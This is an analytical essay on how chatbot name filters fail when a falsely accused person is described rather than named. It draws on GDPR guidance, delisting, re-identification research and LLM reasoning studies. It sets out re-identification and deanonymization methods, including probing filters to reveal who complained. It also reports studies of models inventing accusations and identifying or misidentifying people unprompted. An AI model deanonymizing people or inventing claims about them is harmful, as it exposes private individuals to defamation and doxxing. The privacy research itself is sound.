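CNIL also weighs the harm to the person against the cost to the company. Its examples of harm include hallucinations that wrongly attribute crimes to someone or present a living person as dead. In another example, a public figure asks for a model to stop providing correct information about their office, and the company may in principle refuse because retraining would be so expensive. Clara's request would be much stronger, since the information is false and accuses her of a crime.

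The name filter has a legitimate place in this scheme because it is quick to apply. Under the GDPR, a company normally has a month to respond to a request, or three if the matter is complex or many people have asked. When a company cannot retrain by then, CNIL suggests using a filter until the next training run. The filter would give Clara some protection in the meantime, and the company could remove it once a corrected model was ready.

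CNIL had proposed "robust filters in the system encapsulating the model" in July 2025 too, according to MLex's *AI model providers get French privacy watchdog's views on GDPR applicability* (2025). In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, similarly listed output filters in its Opinion 28/2024 among the technical measures that can reduce the risks to individuals.

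CNIL recommends general rules rather than a list of the people who have complained. These rules would keep personal data out of answers wherever the product does not need to provide it. One method is named entity recognition, software that marks the names of people, places and organizations in a text. A company could use it to replace every personal name with a stand-in, so that "Clara Venn took the bribes" becomes "Person A took the bribes."

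A rule like this protects people who never complain, including those who never learn they have reason to. It also treats both Clara Venns alike. But if the software changes only names, "Person A, the treasurer of Eastmere, took the bribes" still identifies Clara. General-purpose chatbots also have to name people often, such as when someone asks who runs a city or wrote a novel, so a company would probably fall back on a list for those products.

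CNIL allows a list of names if general rules will not work, but asks the company to keep it secure and to check whether the filter's effect on answers could reveal who is on it. In 2024, ChatGPT users showed how easily that can happen by typing in names until they got an error. Encrypting the list would not have stopped them. Anyone who wondered whether Clara had complained could test her name the same way, though an error might mean that someone else with her name had complained.

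CNIL also expects model providers to give the businesses that deploy their models the means to apply such measures. If OpenAI had done this for its name list, businesses using the API could have blocked the same names as ChatGPT. But they would also have received a list of people who had complained, and that list would have been harder to keep secret.

### Search engines and the names they hide

Search engines in Europe have offered a remedy based on names since 2014, when the EU's highest court decided the Google Spain case. Mario Costeja González had objected that a search for his name led to old newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property to recover debts. The court held that a search engine may have to remove such links from the results for a person's name, even if the newspaper lawfully keeps the page online. This removal, known as delisting, leaves the page on the web, and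 searches that don't use the name can still find it.

A search engine can refuse to delist results about a person if their role in public life gives the public an overriding interest in the information. Christakis, writing for the IAPP, argues that the same test applies, with changes, when someone asks a chatbot company to suppress output about them. A company that refuses a public figure's request should still make every reasonable effort to remove what is inaccurate. He expects that filters may eventually be able to remove only the inaccurate parts of an answer, which OpenAI told Schrems it could not do.

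Suppose an old blog post wrongly accuses Clara of taking the bribes, and Google delists it for her name. A chatbot, meanwhile, has a name filter for "Clara Venn". The two remedies work quite differently:

| What the resident types | Search engine after delisting | Chatbot with a name filter |
|---|---|---|
| "Clara Venn" | Other pages about her and her namesakes, without the blog post | An error, once the answer contains her name |
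| "Clara Venn piano lessons" | The piano teacher's website | An error, once the answer contains her name |
| "Eastmere treasurer bribery" | Possibly the blog post | Possibly the accusation, if the answer leaves out her name |

Delisting preserves true statements much better than a name filter does, because it removes only one link from the results for one name. The newspaper article about how Clara reported the bribery stays where it was, and so does everything about the piano teacher. A chatbot company cannot copy this directly, because the model writes a new false answer each time and there is no fixed address to remove.

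Both remedies can fail when someone searches by description. For delisting, this is a deliberate compromise. Much of the delisted material is true and lawfully published, and the aim is to stop a casual search for a name from turning up an old conviction or debt. Delisting mostly achieves that by making the page harder to find. There is no comparable reason to keep a false accusation available to people who search by office, and in a small town those people may well know Clara.

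Outsiders can also work out who used the search-engine remedy, a weakness that CNIL worries about in blocked lists. *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media* (Xue, Magno, Cunha and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this, starting with 283 pages from British news outlets that Google was known to have delisted. An article may mention several people, but Google delists it only for searches on the name of the person who asked. An investigator can therefore search for each name in turn, and if the article is missing for only one of them, that person probably made the request. The researchers identified 80 requesters.

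They also showed that an outsider could find delisted pages without starting from a published list. The 283 pages were often about subjects such as violent crime, drugs and financial misconduct, which suggested where to look for more. In a small trial, they found two delisted links that nobody had reported, along with the names of the people who had requested the delistings. Two links are too few to show how well the method would work on a large scale, but they show that keeping the list secret is not enough to prevent those people from being identified.

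The inference works because searching for the name gives a different result from other searches. A name filter creates the same contrast. A resident of Eastmere could ask a chatbot about "the treasurer" and read that she took bribes, then type "Clara Venn" and get an error. The filter would have kept her name out of the accusation, but the resident could easily take the error as confirmation.

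## How few facts identify a person without a name

A resident of Eastmere needs only the words "the treasurer" to recognize Clara Venn. Most facts reveal much less about who someone is than an office does, but a few of them together can single out one person in a large population. Privacy researchers have studied this since the 1990s, usually to find out whether patients can be identified from medical records that a hospital shares without names. The same arithmetic applies to an accusation that leaves out a name.

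### Sex, birthdate and ZIP code

In 1997, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed how to find the medical record of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, in data that contained no names. She had bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, for twenty dollars. It gave the name, address, ZIP code, birthdate and sex of 54,805 voters. The medical data also included ZIP code, birthdate and sex, so she could look for the same combination in both.

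In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) estimated how many Americans had a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and birthdate. The census does not publish birthdates, so she used 1990 counts of people in each age group in each ZIP code. People aged 45 to 54 can have 2 × 365 × 10 = 7,300 different combinations of sex and birthdate. She counted all residents of that age in a ZIP code as likely to be unique if there were no more than 7,300 of them, and none if there were more.

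By this method, sex, birthdate and ZIP code were enough to single out 87% of the population. The share fell to 53% when the town replaced the ZIP code, and to 18% when the county did.

The weakness of the method is that people don't spread themselves evenly over the calendar. Suppose *n* women in Clara's ZIP code were born in the same year as she was, and every birthday is equally likely. Each of the others misses Clara's birthday with probability 364/365. The chance that all *n* − 1 of them miss it is therefore

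P(alone) = (364/365)^(*n* − 1)

| Women in the area born in the same year | Chance that a given one has her birthday to herself |
|---|---|
| 30 | 92% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 170 | 63% |
| 365 | 37% |
| 729 | 14% |

If Eastmere has 5,000 residents, about 30 of them are women born in any one year, so Clara would very probably be the only woman in town with her birthdate.

The formula is a special case of a result in Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006). If *n* people were born in a given year, the expected number of days on which exactly *k* of them were born is C(*n*, *k*) × 365^(1−*n*) × 364^(*n*−*k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. Setting *k* to 1 and dividing by *n* gives the chance for one person. Golle applied this to the number of men and women of each age in every ZIP code in the 2000 census and found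 that 63% of Americans were unique, compared with 61% in 1990, the year Sweeney had studied.

Golle could not explain why his figure for 1990 was so much lower than hers. He wrote that he lacked details of her method, and guessed that coarse ZIP code data from that census might be partly responsible. But Sweeney's paper sets out her counting rule, which could account for most of the gap. When a group has exactly as many people as there are combinations, she counts everyone in it as unique, though only about 37% of them would be. Her 87% would fall to about 61% if the people she counted had, on average, a 70% chance of being unique, which is well within the possible range.

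The law professor Jane Bambauer noticed a similar mistake in a website that Sweeney's laboratory had built to let people check how identifiable they were, and told the epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones. In *Press and Reporting Considerations for Recent Re-Identification Demonstration Attacks*, Barth-Jones (2013) calculated that the site's method would classify 98% of the 2010 population as easily identifiable, when the correct figure was 62%. The site's explanation, AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, describes the older estimate as "at most 87 percent". The better formula gives 61%, 63% and 62% for three censuses, so the figure to use is a little over 60%.

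The share falls steeply when the facts are less exact. Golle found that sex, ZIP code and year of birth identified only 0.2% of Americans, and adding the month of birth raised this to 4.2%. With sex, full birthdate and county, 14.8% were unique, but 43.6% shared these facts with no more than four other people. A reader who has narrowed an accusation to five women in a county needs only one more fact to identify the woman, such as that she works at Eastmere town hall.

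### Putting names to the records

A combination of facts that only one person has identifies that person only if someone can find it alongside a name. Sweeney, Abu and Winn (2013), in *Identifying Participants in the Personal Genome Project by Name*, tried to name volunteers who had posted their DNA and medical histories online without their names. Of 1,130 public profiles, 579 gave sex, full birthdate and ZIP code. They looked up each combination in a sample of voter registrations and on a public records website, and kept a name if it was the only match. They also unpacked the DNA files that volunteers had uploaded, since some of the file names contained the volunteer's name. The project's staff then checked the results.

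| Where the name came from | Names found | Share of the 579 profiles | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter lists | 130 | 22% | 93% |
| Public records website | 156 | 27% | 87% |
| Names inside files | 103 | 18% | 82% |
| All three combined | 241 | 42% | 84%, or up to 97% allowing for nicknames |

Press reports made this result sound larger than it was. Some readers would have concluded that the researchers had named 84 to 97% of all the participants, but those percentages apply only to the 241 profiles for which they proposed a name. Barth-Jones also objected that about 80 of the names came only from the file names. Those matches are not evidence that birthdates and ZIP codes identify people. He calculated that without them, the researchers had correctly named between 23% and 27% of the 579.

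He is right to leave them out, and the result is much lower than the 60% or so who are unique. Sweeney and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to their voter data, which covered an estimated 72% of registered voters, and partly to volunteers who had moved to another ZIP code between filling in their profiles and appearing in the public records. A more determined searcher with better lists would match more volunteers. The Personal Genome Project (2013) replied that its participants should never have believed they were anonymous and that many were open about which profile was theirs. That reduces the harm the test did, but it doesn't affect whether the matching worked.

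Sweeney's laboratory and Bloomberg News ran another test that is closer to Clara's situation. They collected 2011 newspaper stories from Washington State about people who had gone to the hospital, chose 90 people whom the stories identified by name or address, and looked for them in a state database of hospital stays that contained no names. They matched 40 of the 90, or 44%. Barth-Jones instead divides the 40 matches by all 648,384 hospitalizations in the database and gets a risk of 1 in 16,200, lower than the lifetime odds of being struck by lightning, but the researchers never tried to find most of those patients. Clara has been in the newspaper too, so the rate for people in the news is a better guide to her risk than the rate for all patients.

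### What more facts add

Public sources usually have more facts about a person than sex, birthdate and ZIP code. Imperial College London's *Anonymising personal data ‘not enough to protect privacy’, shows new study* quotes an example from Luc Rocher, one of the researchers who studied longer lists of facts. New York has many men in their thirties, but far fewer who were also born on January 5, drive a red sports car and live with two daughters and a dog.

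Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, set out to answer a common defense of releasing data without names. If a file covers only 1% of a population, the argument goes, someone who finds a matching record can't be sure that it belongs to the right person, because someone outside the file might match too. The researchers built a statistical model that learns from a sample how common each attribute is and which attributes tend to go together. From this it estimates *p*, the probability that a random person has a particular combination. In a population of *n* people, the chance that nobody else shares it is

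P(unique) = (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

This is the birthday formula with *p* in place of 1/365. The team tested the model on 210 populations built from census and survey data. In the American census data, when the model rated a person as more than 95% likely to be unique, it was wrong about 5% of the time.

Given Governor Weld's sex, birthdate and ZIP code, the model estimated a 58% chance that he was the only person with that combination and a 77% chance that Sweeney had identified the right man. The second figure is higher because a match can be correct by luck even when other people fit. If three people share a combination, a guess is right one time in three. Adding that Weld had five children would have raised the chance of a correct match to 99.8%.

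The paper's best-known result, as described in its abstract, is that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans, but the calculation covered people in Massachusetts. Stephen Evans, a professor of pharmacoepidemiology, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at data anonymisation and privacy* (2019) that almost all the examples use exact birthdates and postcodes, which Britain's medical research databases don't give to researchers. He thought the danger was much greater for public data from social media.

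His objection also limits what we can conclude about chatbots from the 99.98% figure. A chatbot's answer about a bribery case is unlikely to include the suspect's ZIP code and much more likely to include her job, her employer and the events she took part in. Those details can rule out more people than a birthdate does.

### Measuring facts in bits

To compare facts as different as a birthdate and a job, researchers measure them in bits. A fact true of half the population carries one bit of information, because it halves the number of candidates. A fact true of a quarter carries two bits, and in general, a fact true of a fraction *p* of people carries −log₂ *p* bits. If two facts are independent, meaning that one gives no clue about the other, their bits add up. Picking one person from 340 million, roughly the US population, takes log₂ 340,000,000, or about 28.3 bits.

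The mathematician John D. Cook calculates in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that, on average, a ZIP code carries 13.8 bits of information, a birthday without the year 8.5, an age 6.4 and a person's sex 1. Together, these usual quasi-identifiers carry 29.7 bits, slightly more than the 28.3 required to identify one person.

With a surplus this small, many people still share their combination with someone else. The 29.7 bits allow about 870 million combinations. If 340 million people were spread across them at random, roughly 68% would have a combination to themselves, close to Golle's 63%. The real figure is lower partly because some ZIP codes are crowded.

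Averages also understate how much information a rare value provides. Living in a town of 5,000 people gives 16 bits, over two more than the average ZIP code. "The treasurer of Eastmere" gives the full 28.3 bits, because only one person in the country holds that office.

### Counting the descriptions of Clara

Suppose that people can find out 15 facts about Clara, such as where she studied, what she did before she became treasurer and how many children she has. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each fact be true of one person in ten and independent of the rest. Each then carries 3.3 bits. After *k* facts, the expected number of other Americans who fit the description by coincidence is

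340,000,000 / 10^*k*

On average, eight facts leave 3.4 other people who fit the description, and nine leave 0.34. With nine facts, there is a 71% chance that nobody else fits, and a tenth raises this to 97%.

A description can use any nine of the 15 facts, or more than nine. The number of ways to choose *k* facts from 15 is C(15, *k*), so the number of sufficiently detailed descriptions is

C(15, 9) + C(15, 10) + … + C(15, 15) = 5,005 + 3,003 + 1,365 + 455 + 105 + 15 + 1 = 9,949

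A name filter needs one entry for "Clara Venn", but a filter that listed descriptions would need 9,949 entries for her, each of which could be worded in many ways.

Assuming that facts are independent makes identification look easier than it is. If Clara worked as an accountant, the fact that she also studied accounting rules out few additional people. Real facts commonly overlap like this, so nine of them would often leave more than 0.34 people. But some combinations are rarer than independence predicts. If one person in a thousand is an accountant and one in a thousand is a boxer, far fewer than one in a million may be both.

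Facts also differ in how much they reveal, and this matters more. If Clara's office replaces one of the 15 facts, all 2^14 = 16,384 descriptions that mention it identify her. Another 3,473 identify her without the office because they contain at least nine of the other facts. In total, 19,857 descriptions identify her, about 60% of the possible selections from the list. The shortest, "the treasurer of Eastmere", is also the one a chatbot is most likely to use.

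### Readers who already know her

All these calculations concern whether anyone else fits a description, which is separate from whether a reader will recognize the person. Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015) stressed this difference in *Supplementary Materials for "How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization"*, replying to a paper about credit card records that de Montjoye had co-written. They argued that knowing a record is unique doesn't reveal the person's identity, because someone must still link it to a source that contains names.

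This objection is correct, so the 60% figure does not directly measure how many people a given reader could name. But Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) pointed out in *Health Data in an Open World* that the objection is no reassurance when the reader already knows the facts that make someone unique, or can easily find them online. Clara's sister would immediately recognize her birthdate in a chatbot's answer. A stranger would not, but could search for it or give the description to a language model that can work out whom it fits.

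People near Clara have another advantage, which is that they are choosing from a much smaller group. If a resident asks who took the bribes in Eastmere, the question has already ruled out everyone who has nothing to do with the town. The same 15 one-in-ten facts then go much further:

| Who the reader is choosing from | Number of people | Bits needed | Facts that leave less than one other match | Descriptions that contain enough facts |
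|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 340 million | 28.3 | 9 | 9,949 |
| Eastmere | 5,000 | 12.3 | 4 | 32,192 |
| Eastmere town hall | 40 | 5.3 | 2 | 32,752 |

There are only 32,768 possible selections from 15 facts, including the empty one. For Clara's colleagues, any two facts will probably do.

Census data show that fewer facts are needed to identify someone in a smaller group. In *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, Abowd and Hawes (2022) report that sex and age in years made 44% of Americans unique in their census block. Blocks had 29 residents on average in 2010. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, the share was over 95%. Golle had found that nearly the same facts, sex and year of birth, singled out just 0.2% of people within a ZIP code. Abowd and Hawes list neighbors and landlords among those who could use such knowledge to find somebody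 in the published statistics.

Matching can also quickly become less reliable as the group grows. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives a formula for predicting this decline from small tests. In the paper's example, a method that picks the right person 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% of the time among 1,000 would be right only about 21% of the time among 10,000. So a description could almost certainly identify Clara in her own office even if it were nearly useless to someone searching a city.

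Colleagues also know things that are in no database. Everyone in the town hall might know who "the woman who complained about the paving contract in March" is, but a company reviewing its chatbot's answers would see nothing in that phrase to suggest a particular person.

Sometimes a description fits two people, say Clara and the town's deputy treasurer. Readers can't be certain which one it describes, but they may still settle on one. If they choose the deputy, the falsehood harms someone it was never about, who may not know that the chatbot generated it.

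### What defamation law and the GDPR require

Courts dealt with accusations that leave out the name long before computers existed. In an 1828 case before the Court of Appeals of South Carolina, a man named Thornton had mentioned "my friend" in an advertisement, and someone printed a reply about Thornton and his friend. The court saw little doubt that the friend was the plaintiff. It cited an older rule that if someone says to a servant "thou servest a traitor", the servant's master may sue. "Owen Hale's wife took the bribes" identifies Clara in the same way, through her relation to someone else.

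American courts often rely on the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs. Under section 564, a defamatory statement concerns a person if the recipient correctly, or mistakenly but reasonably, understands that it was meant to refer to that person. An Arizona law handbook, vLex's *"Of and Concerning" the Plaintiff*, explains that the statement therefore need not contain a name. If readers reasonably took the deputy treasurer to be the person accused, the deputy treasurer could rely on the rule about mistakes. The American Law Institute's *Torts: Defamation and Privacy* project is now revising the Restatement's treatment of the subject.

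A statement can also identify someone when only some readers know who is meant. The Digital Media Law Project's *Who Can Sue For Defamation* gives the example of a statement that "a local policeman who recently had an auto accident" had been drinking on duty. Most readers wouldn't know which officer this was, but those who had heard about the accident would. In New Zealand, according to a legal guide from Defamation Update, initials, a nickname or, in some cases, a job can identify a person.

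A Pennsylvania case shows how a few details can identify an unnamed person in a small community. According to Pfeiffer Law's *Are You Talkin' To Me?*, a broadcaster discussed a student's report that she had been raped, and a speaker suggested that the encounter may have been consensual. Nobody on the program named her, but the broadcast mentioned that she had left a party at the University of Pennsylvania in a Nissan and gone back to her dormitory at Bryn Mawr, a small college nearby. Two students swore that the news about her spread quickly across the campus. The court decided that, at a college of that size, these details were enough to identify her.

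More recently, in *Ruiz v Laophermsook*, a New York appeals court revived a defamation claim that a lower court had dismissed in 2023, over statements on a LinkedIn page. The judges repeated that a statement does not have to name the plaintiff. But the plaintiff must prove that the statement referred to them and that a reader could reasonably have taken it that way. New York Appellate Digest (2013) quotes another decision, *Dong v Hai*, which warned that this burden is "not a light one". Clara could probably meet it for "the treasurer of Eastmere" by showing the town's website. For "a local official", she would need testimony from readers who understood it to mean her, and the court might still not be convinced.

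The GDPR protects people even if they can be identified only indirectly. According to its introductory text, regulators should consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. Rocher and colleagues write that the regulation still covers data without obvious identifiers if someone could re-identify the people in it. They also read it as protecting every individual in a dataset, so a company could not defend itself by showing that most of them were hard to identify.

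Defamation courts decide whether a statement identifies someone by what readers understood, while data protection authorities consider what somebody could find out. If Clara sued for defamation over the sentence "The bribes went to a woman born on March 4, 1971, who works at Eastmere town hall," she would have to show that a reader could reasonably connect it with her. Under the GDPR, the sentence could count as identifying her if a list of the town's employees and their birthdates exists and someone is reasonably likely to consult it.

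## How language models answer when a person is described, not named

A resident of Eastmere who hears about the bribery might ask a chatbot, "Did the treasurer of Eastmere take bribes?" The resident may not know the treasurer's name, or may know it and still use the title, as people often do with officeholders. The name filter leaves Clara Venn exposed here only if the model accuses her in reply, and it might not, because a falsehood that appears in answers about "Clara Venn" won't necessarily appear in answers about her job.

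### Three possible answers

| Answer | What the model did | Effect of the name filter |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, Clara Venn pleaded guilty." | Connected the office with Clara and printed her name | Halts the answer |
| "Yes, she pleaded guilty." | Accused her without printing her name | None, so the resident reads the accusation |
| "I have no information about Eastmere's treasurer." | Never connected the office with Clara | None, and Clara doesn't need it |

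The wording of the question probably has a large effect on whether the answer includes the person's name. A useful answer to "Who is the treasurer of Eastmere?" will contain a name, so the filter will halt it. The name is less necessary in an answer about what the treasurer did, which can use "the treasurer" or "she" instead.

A model that cannot connect the office of Eastmere treasurer with Clara may still accuse her. Articles about the affair contain "Eastmere", "treasurer" and "bribery" close together, so the model may learn to associate the office directly with the crime. It could then write "the treasurer took the bribes", and Clara's neighbors would know it meant her.

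Researchers who study how models combine facts call such links shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" only because her name and the country appeared together in its training text. Shortcuts would spoil the measurement, so the researchers left out any question whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. In Clara's case, though, a shortcut would be enough to spread the accusation.

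### From the description to the name

If the accusation does depend on Clara herself, the model must first identify her from her office. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models often fail at this step. They invented celebrities and gave GPT-3 extra training on sentences about them, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, with the name always first for some facts and the description always first for others. The researchers then tested whether the model could give the description from the name and the name from the description.

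| Order in training | Correct when the question used the same order | Correct when the question reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a model was trained only on text that put the name before the description, and was then given the description and asked for the name, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models, more data and extra examples in both orders did not help.

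Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not identify her son when given her name. The researchers treat this result as tentative because they did not know what GPT-4's training text contained, and its post-training may have discouraged answers about private individuals. But Llama-1 models without such post-training showed the same gap.

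The reversal curse could protect Clara by accident, but how much depends on the word order in articles about her. If a model learned about her from "Clara Venn, the treasurer of Eastmere", where the name comes first, it would fail to name her when asked who the treasurer is. "Eastmere treasurer Clara Venn" puts the office first, the order in which GPT-3 recovered the name almost every time. Newspapers use both, often in the same article, so the protection is probably weak when a question describes her by office. It should be stronger for details that reporters tend to add after a name, such as where someone went to school.

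Later work has made the reversal curse look less fundamental. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) say it persists in models trained on trillions of words and word fragments because a few things come up constantly in text and most come up rarely. A rare fact may never appear in both orders. They trained models on each text twice, once forward and once backward with the names left intact, and performance on reversed questions improved greatly. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's score on reversed questions from near zero to 50% by changing only the data used for extra training.

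*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) explains why some of these remedies work. A model learns to produce a name from a description when its training makes it predict that name, and it seems to store the name-to-description and description-to-name links separately. A developer who wants better recall can therefore train a model this way, which would remove Clara's accidental protection.

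A model can also reverse statements too readily. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that some statements have no valid reverse. "Clara Venn is an Eastmere official" doesn't imply that any given Eastmere official is Clara. A model that reversed this sentence might name her whenever a resident asked about a corrupt official in the town.

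None of this applies when the connection is already in the model's context. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 had no trouble reversing a statement that was in the prompt. So the order of words in the training text no longer matters if a chatbot has just opened the town's website or a resident has pasted in an article.

### An answer that depends on an unprinted name

If the model identifies Clara from the office, it must then connect Clara to the accusation to answer the resident. This is a two-hop question, where the first hop goes from a description to a person and the second from that person to a fact about them. A model can make both hops without printing the name.

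Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example involving a place. Researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is, and found that it internally represented Texas first and then connected Texas with Austin. When they replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. A filter that listed "Texas" would not have caught the answer "Austin", even though the model had used Texas to reach it.

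Models do something similar with people, though not reliably. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, built 45,595 two-hop prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", and tested them on three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. At the end of the description, they converted the model's internal numbers into next-word probabilities and checked how probable "Stevie Wonder" was. They then compared this with the probability after a prompt about a different song or a different relation.

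The description that fitted Stevie Wonder made his name more probable inside the model in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Strengthening this internal recall brought the final answer closer to the one the model gave for his actual name in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, but more than 80% of the time for some kinds of question. Larger models were better at the first step, recalling the name from the description, but hardly any better at the second, using it to answer the question.

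More recent studies disagree about how well models do this, mainly because they test different facts. Three of them suggest that an obscure person has some protection:

- *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) gave models including GPT-4o extra training on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one they had already learned.
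- Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained a standard model on an artificial collection of text. It answered almost no two-hop questions if the entity in the middle had not appeared in any two-hop training example.
- *Physics of Language Models* (2026) used a simple two-hop question about birth years. Most models were close to random guessing, and even the largest, with eight billion weights, lost most of its small advantage when the prompt also contained a few hundred words of background text.

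Leading commercial models do much better with famous people and well-known facts. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested them on questions such as the day of the month on which the Best Actress winner for a 1966 film was born. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. For the two newer models, the question was followed by a meaningless count from 1 to 300, without which they scored 17% and 46%. Greenblatt also warns of a small chance that Gemini was doing hidden reasoning.

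Greenblatt avoided descriptions like "17th US president" because they are so common in text that a model can treat them almost as names, which removes the first hop. "The president of France" probably works like a name too. He also left out the birthdays of Miss America winners, because not all winners are famous enough for models to have memorized their birthdays. "The treasurer of Eastmere" is a much rarer description, and few pages would connect either the office or the accusation with Clara, so her case looks more like the experiments with invented facts.

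But many chatbots now write out their reasoning before they answer, which turns a two-hop question into two easy ones. The model can write "The treasurer of Eastmere is Clara Venn" and then generate text about Clara Venn. If the product hides this reasoning and the filter checks only the final answer, the resident could still read "Yes, she pleaded guilty", even though the name appeared in the reasoning a few lines earlier.

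### Why a familiar name can prompt an invention

The experiments on two-hop questions mostly concern facts, whereas the accusation against Clara is false. Models seem to invent such claims partly because of how they respond to familiar names.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found two patterns in the numbers that Google's Gemma 2 models calculate at the last piece of a name. One appeared almost only with names the model could recall facts about, and the other almost only with names it could not. The patterns held for basketball players, films, songs and cities. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the smallest model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar things, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" pattern made it invent details about a player who did not exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma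 model and in Llama 3.1.

Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude, where declining to answer is the default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates a "known entity" pattern, which switches the default off. Claude declines when asked about an unfamiliar name, such as the made-up "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the pattern for Batkin, Claude answered that he played chess. The same thing can happen without interference if a name is familiar but the model has little other information about the person. For example, two newspaper articles might make Clara's name familiar enough to switch off the default without giving the model a reliable account of what she did.

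Neither study tested descriptions, so it's unclear how one would affect this mechanism. If "the treasurer of Eastmere" doesn't activate the pattern, the model should decline, and Clara would be safer when described by her office than when named. However, the description includes a town's name, and Ferrando and colleagues found that cities activate these patterns too. A familiar town might switch off the default of declining and lead the model to invent something about its treasurer.

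### Naming people from text without names

Researchers have also given models texts about people with the names removed and asked who each person is. This tests only the first hop, from description to name. The texts are much longer than a resident's question, but the results show how well a model can identify someone without being given a name.

Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, removed the names from 10,000 Wikipedia biographies and gave models the first 1,000 characters of each. GPT-4 got at least part of the name right for 71% of them. The test was generous, since it allowed five guesses and would have accepted "Max Orwell" for George Orwell. On 7,673 Swiss court rulings, only two small models trained on legal text identified anyone, and they identified the same one person. The researchers tried GPT-4 on just 50 of the rulings, and it kept answering that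 the person was not in the text, possibly because of its privacy training.

Results improved when models could also read the news. The researchers had already identified the person in each of seven rulings by hand. Given relevant newspaper articles, GPT-4 named five of the seven at least in part. In 2023, someone had to collect those articles for the model. Models with web search can now find them on their own, which has made identification much easier.

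Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether models could identify people from 822 artificial interviews that contained no personal names. Each interview was based on a real person who had discussed their life on Reddit and linked to public web pages. When told to identify the person, the five best setups succeeded 47 to 48% of the time. Without search, three models still identified between 15% and 28% of the people from memory, while the older GPT-4.1 Mini identified 2.8%. Once a search result contained the right person, the models identified them 91% of the time, so the main difficulty was finding the page.

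These rates would be lower for most people, because everyone in the test had put a good deal about themselves online. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, they could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) did better with the scientists among those interviewees in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. According to Wen and Li, they identified nine of 33. Research on a specific topic leaves a public record, and so does holding a town office. "The treasurer of Eastmere" is easier to identify than any of these interviewees, because one page on the town's website gives the name.

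A model may also identify someone without being asked. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that models with access to other records sometimes connected people with their names during ordinary tasks, though they did so more often when asked. The researchers also repeated a well-known experiment that matched anonymous Netflix users to named ones from very few clues in their ratings. The models identified 79.2% of the anonymous users, compared with 56.0% for an older method designed for the purpose. A resident who asked for a summary of a council report that mentioned only "the treasurer" could therefore receive Clara's name without wanting it, though a name filter would stop that answer.

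A name filter would not stop answers that describe a person without naming her, and Wen and Li's test shows how common these could be. When they told the models not to identify anyone, average accuracy on a set of 143 interviews fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, but 58% of the answers that withheld the name still gave a substantial description of the person. One answer printed "Identity withheld" and then described a research fellow in biochemical engineering, including the two institutions involved, which anyone could have typed into a search engine.

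A model could also match such a description to the wrong person. When the right name was in the search results but the model gave a different answer, it named another specific person 82% of the time. If a chatbot made this mistake about Eastmere, it might attach the accusation to the deputy treasurer.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have compared how often a model repeats a false claim about a real person when the question names the person and when it only describes them. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They asked 13 models for the same facts while changing only the name in the question, for example from "David Guetta" to the musician's pseudonym, "Jack Back". One model answered "DJ" for the first and "actor" for the second.

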